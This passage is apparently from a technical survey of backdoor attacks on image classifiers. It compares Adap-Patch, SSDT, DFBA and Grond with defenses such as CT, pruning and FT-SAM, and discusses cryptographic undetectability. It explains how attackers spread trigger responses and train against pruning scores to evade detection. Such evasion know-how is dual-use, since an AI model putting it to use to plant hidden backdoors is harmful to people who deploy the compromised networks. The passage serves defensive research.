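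Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested Adap-Patch against CT, another group's defense. CT trains a network on the suspect data and on clean images with random labels. The random labels destroy the network's ability to recognize ordinary objects, such as frogs and trucks, but leave its response to the trigger intact. CT then flags as poisoned any image whose given label the network still predicts. The table shows the share of poisoned images found and, in brackets, the number of clean images flagged by mistake.

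| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% (1,568) | 72% (116) |
| 2.5% | 100% (518) | 87% (20) |
| 1% | 100% (73) | 99% (570) |
| 0.5% | 100% (5) | 64% (154) |
| 0.3% | 100% (222) | 57% (3,825) |

Adap-Patch makes stamped images harder for CT to find, but not consistently. CT missed six of 500 at a 1% poisoning rate and 692 of 2,500 at 5%. Xu, Koffas and colleagues call CT effective against the attack, but they don't report the attack's success rate after retraining without the flagged images. With 692 stamped images still in the training set, that rate could remain high.

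### Prominent channels that remain

Attacks that hide stamped images among clean ones in the last layer can still leave detectable channels that respond to the trigger. Xu, Koffas and colleagues found channels with unusually high trigger-activated changes even in attacks designed to hide images this way.

An attack can pass the cluster test and still produce a large trigger-activated change because the two measurements use different comparisons. The cluster test compares a stamped frog with real airplanes, while the trigger-activated change compares it with the same frog without the stamp. Suppose frogs have average activations of (4, 0) on two channels and airplanes have (0, 4). A stamped frog that is indistinguishable from an airplane must move from (4, 0) to (0, 4), a distance of about 5.7. The closer its activations are to those of airplanes, the more they must differ from those of an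 ordinary frog. This example doesn't show how many channels must share the change.

SSDT, for example, hides the difference between the activations of triggered and clean images and works only on chosen source classes. It gives each image its own trigger instead of a fixed stamped patch, and the attacker also controls training. On CIFAR-10, each of the four pruning methods described earlier still reduced the attack's success rate from 90.30% to between 0.60% and 3.30%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

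DFBA is at the opposite extreme from a distributed backdoor. The attacker edits a trained network so that a single channel in each layer except the output layer carries the trigger. A defender therefore has few channels to remove, and the four pruning methods reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%.

### Spreading the response with Grond

Grond, an attack by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, targets the outlying channels that a pruning defense would pick out. The attacker, who trains the network and then delivers it, repeatedly weakens these channels during training, so the response to the trigger has to spread over more channels. Grond's trigger is an almost invisible pattern over the whole image, computed to resemble features of the target class, so the main results don't apply directly to stamped patches.

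AdvDoor provides a useful comparison because the researchers gave it the same trigger and target class. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate:

| Defense | AdvDoor | Grond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.04% |
| Fine-pruning | 98.69% | 99.73% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 28.83% | 94.01% |
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | 6.13% | 87.89% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 44.60% | 85.22% |
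| FT-SAM | 1.23% | 80.07% |

The trigger alone therefore can't explain why Grond survives. The result for Channel Lipschitz Pruning is the least informative, because Grond uses a version of that defense's score during training and is in effect trained against it. The results for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and FT-SAM are better evidence that the effect carries over to other defenses.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues then gave the defender access to Grond's trigger and removed the channels that responded to it most. Clean accuracy fell as well. In their tests of ten other attacks, by contrast, some threshold separated the backdoor from the main task. They take this as evidence that the backdoor has spread over more channels. The trigger's resemblance to the target class, "bird", may also contribute, since some of the channels that respond to it may be the ones that recognize birds. Measuring the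 loss of accuracy for each class would help separate the two explanations, because removing bird detectors should mainly reduce accuracy on birds.

Grond fails against some defenses in some settings. On DenseNet121, another convolutional network, FT-SAM reduced Grond's success rate from 81.07% to 16.91%. CT found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 115 of 1,250 at 2.5%, and it flagged 7,220 clean images along with them. CT also requires the training data, which a customer who buys a finished network doesn't have.

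Xu, Koffas and colleagues adapted Grond to vision transformers by weakening attention heads instead of channels. On one transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the attack still had a success rate of 98.10% after the FT-SAM defense. But that network's clean accuracy was only 80.24% before any defense, low enough that a customer might have rejected it. The CIFAR-10 transformers in the study of backdoor directions averaged 95.4%.

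### The same method with a stamped patch

To test whether Grond's injection method also works without its special trigger, Xu, Koffas and colleagues combined it with other attacks, including the patch-based BadNets. The method raised every attack's success rate after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and BadNets was among the attacks that gained most. Without the method, pruning had reduced the BadNets success rate to 1.06%. The researchers show the new rates only in a chart and don't report results for the combination against FT-SAM.

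In another experiment, they shrank a photograph of an automobile to 8 by 8 pixels, stamped it on 5% of the training images and trained the network with Grond's method. When they changed the labels of the stamped images, as in the standard patch attack, the success rate was 100% both before and after Channel Lipschitz Pruning. FT-SAM reduced it to 12.17% when the target class was automobile and to 7.39% when it was airplane. It also lowered clean accuracy from about 94% to about 91%.

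With this patch, spreading the response defeated the pruning rule the attacker had trained against, but retraining still removed most of the backdoor. Xu, Koffas and colleagues think the automobile picture represents its class less well than their computed trigger does. The labels may matter too. When the team used the invisible trigger with changed labels at the same poisoning rate, FT-SAM reduced the success rate to zero. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, though, FT-SAM had no effect on that attack, which still succeeded on 99.04% of images.

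They also tried to limit the changes inside the network by altering only the training data. The strongest version, again with an invisible trigger, succeeded on 90.78% of images without a defense but on only 5.84% after Channel Lipschitz Pruning. Weaker versions left smaller traces only because the backdoor worked less well. A data-only attack may still be able to spread the response across more channels, but Grond's success clearly depends on controlling the training.

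### Cryptographic undetectability

Grond is hard to detect with the defenses its designers tested. Cryptographers call a backdoor "undetectable" only if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. A proof of this would rule out future efficient tests as well as existing ones, but only under its assumptions. These normally include the hardness of some mathematical problem, a particular type of network, and an attacker who can set or influence the weights. Such a proof does not apply to a network that learned a patch from stamped photographs in ordinary training.

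The definition also assumes that the tester doesn't have the trigger. A fixed patch is hard to keep secret, because anyone who obtains one stamped image can paste the pattern onto other images and watch the predictions change. An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A defender can fine-tune or replace a network without knowing whether it contains a backdoor, and a proof of undetectability alone doesn't show that the backdoor would survive.

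### Comparison of the attacks

An asterisk marks attacks whose results do not come from a plain stamped patch.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Signature reduced | Defense resisted | Defense that still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, FC and LBA* | Training images in the tests by Li and colleagues | Early fall in loss | None shown | ABL, below 0.1% |
| Copies of a harmless image, with the BadNets patch | Training images | Stamped images as the only very easy group | None shown | HARVEY, at most 0.78% |
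| Pruning-aware attack (sunglasses, Post-it note; also speech*) | Training | Separate channels for the trigger | Pruning of dormant channels | Fine-pruning, 0% in some cases |
| Tan and Shokri, white square | Training | Different activations for stamped and clean images | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, pruning by activation difference | None shown; filtering with a newly trained network is plausible if the defender has the data |
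| Adap-Patch | Training images | Separation in the last layers | CT in part | CT finds 57% to 99% of poisoned images; success rate after retraining not reported |
| SSDT* | Training | Different activations for stamped and clean images | None of the four pruning methods | All four, at most 3.30% |
| Grond* | Training and weights | Outlying channels | All four pruning methods and FT-SAM on ResNet-18 | FT-SAM on DenseNet121; CT at 5% poisoning if the defender has the data |
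| Grond's method with BadNets | Training and weights | Outlying channels | Adversarial Neuron Pruning, at least in part | Not reported |
| Grond's method with a stamped automobile and changed labels | Training and weights | Outlying channels | Channel Lipschitz Pruning | FT-SAM, 7.39% to 12.17% |
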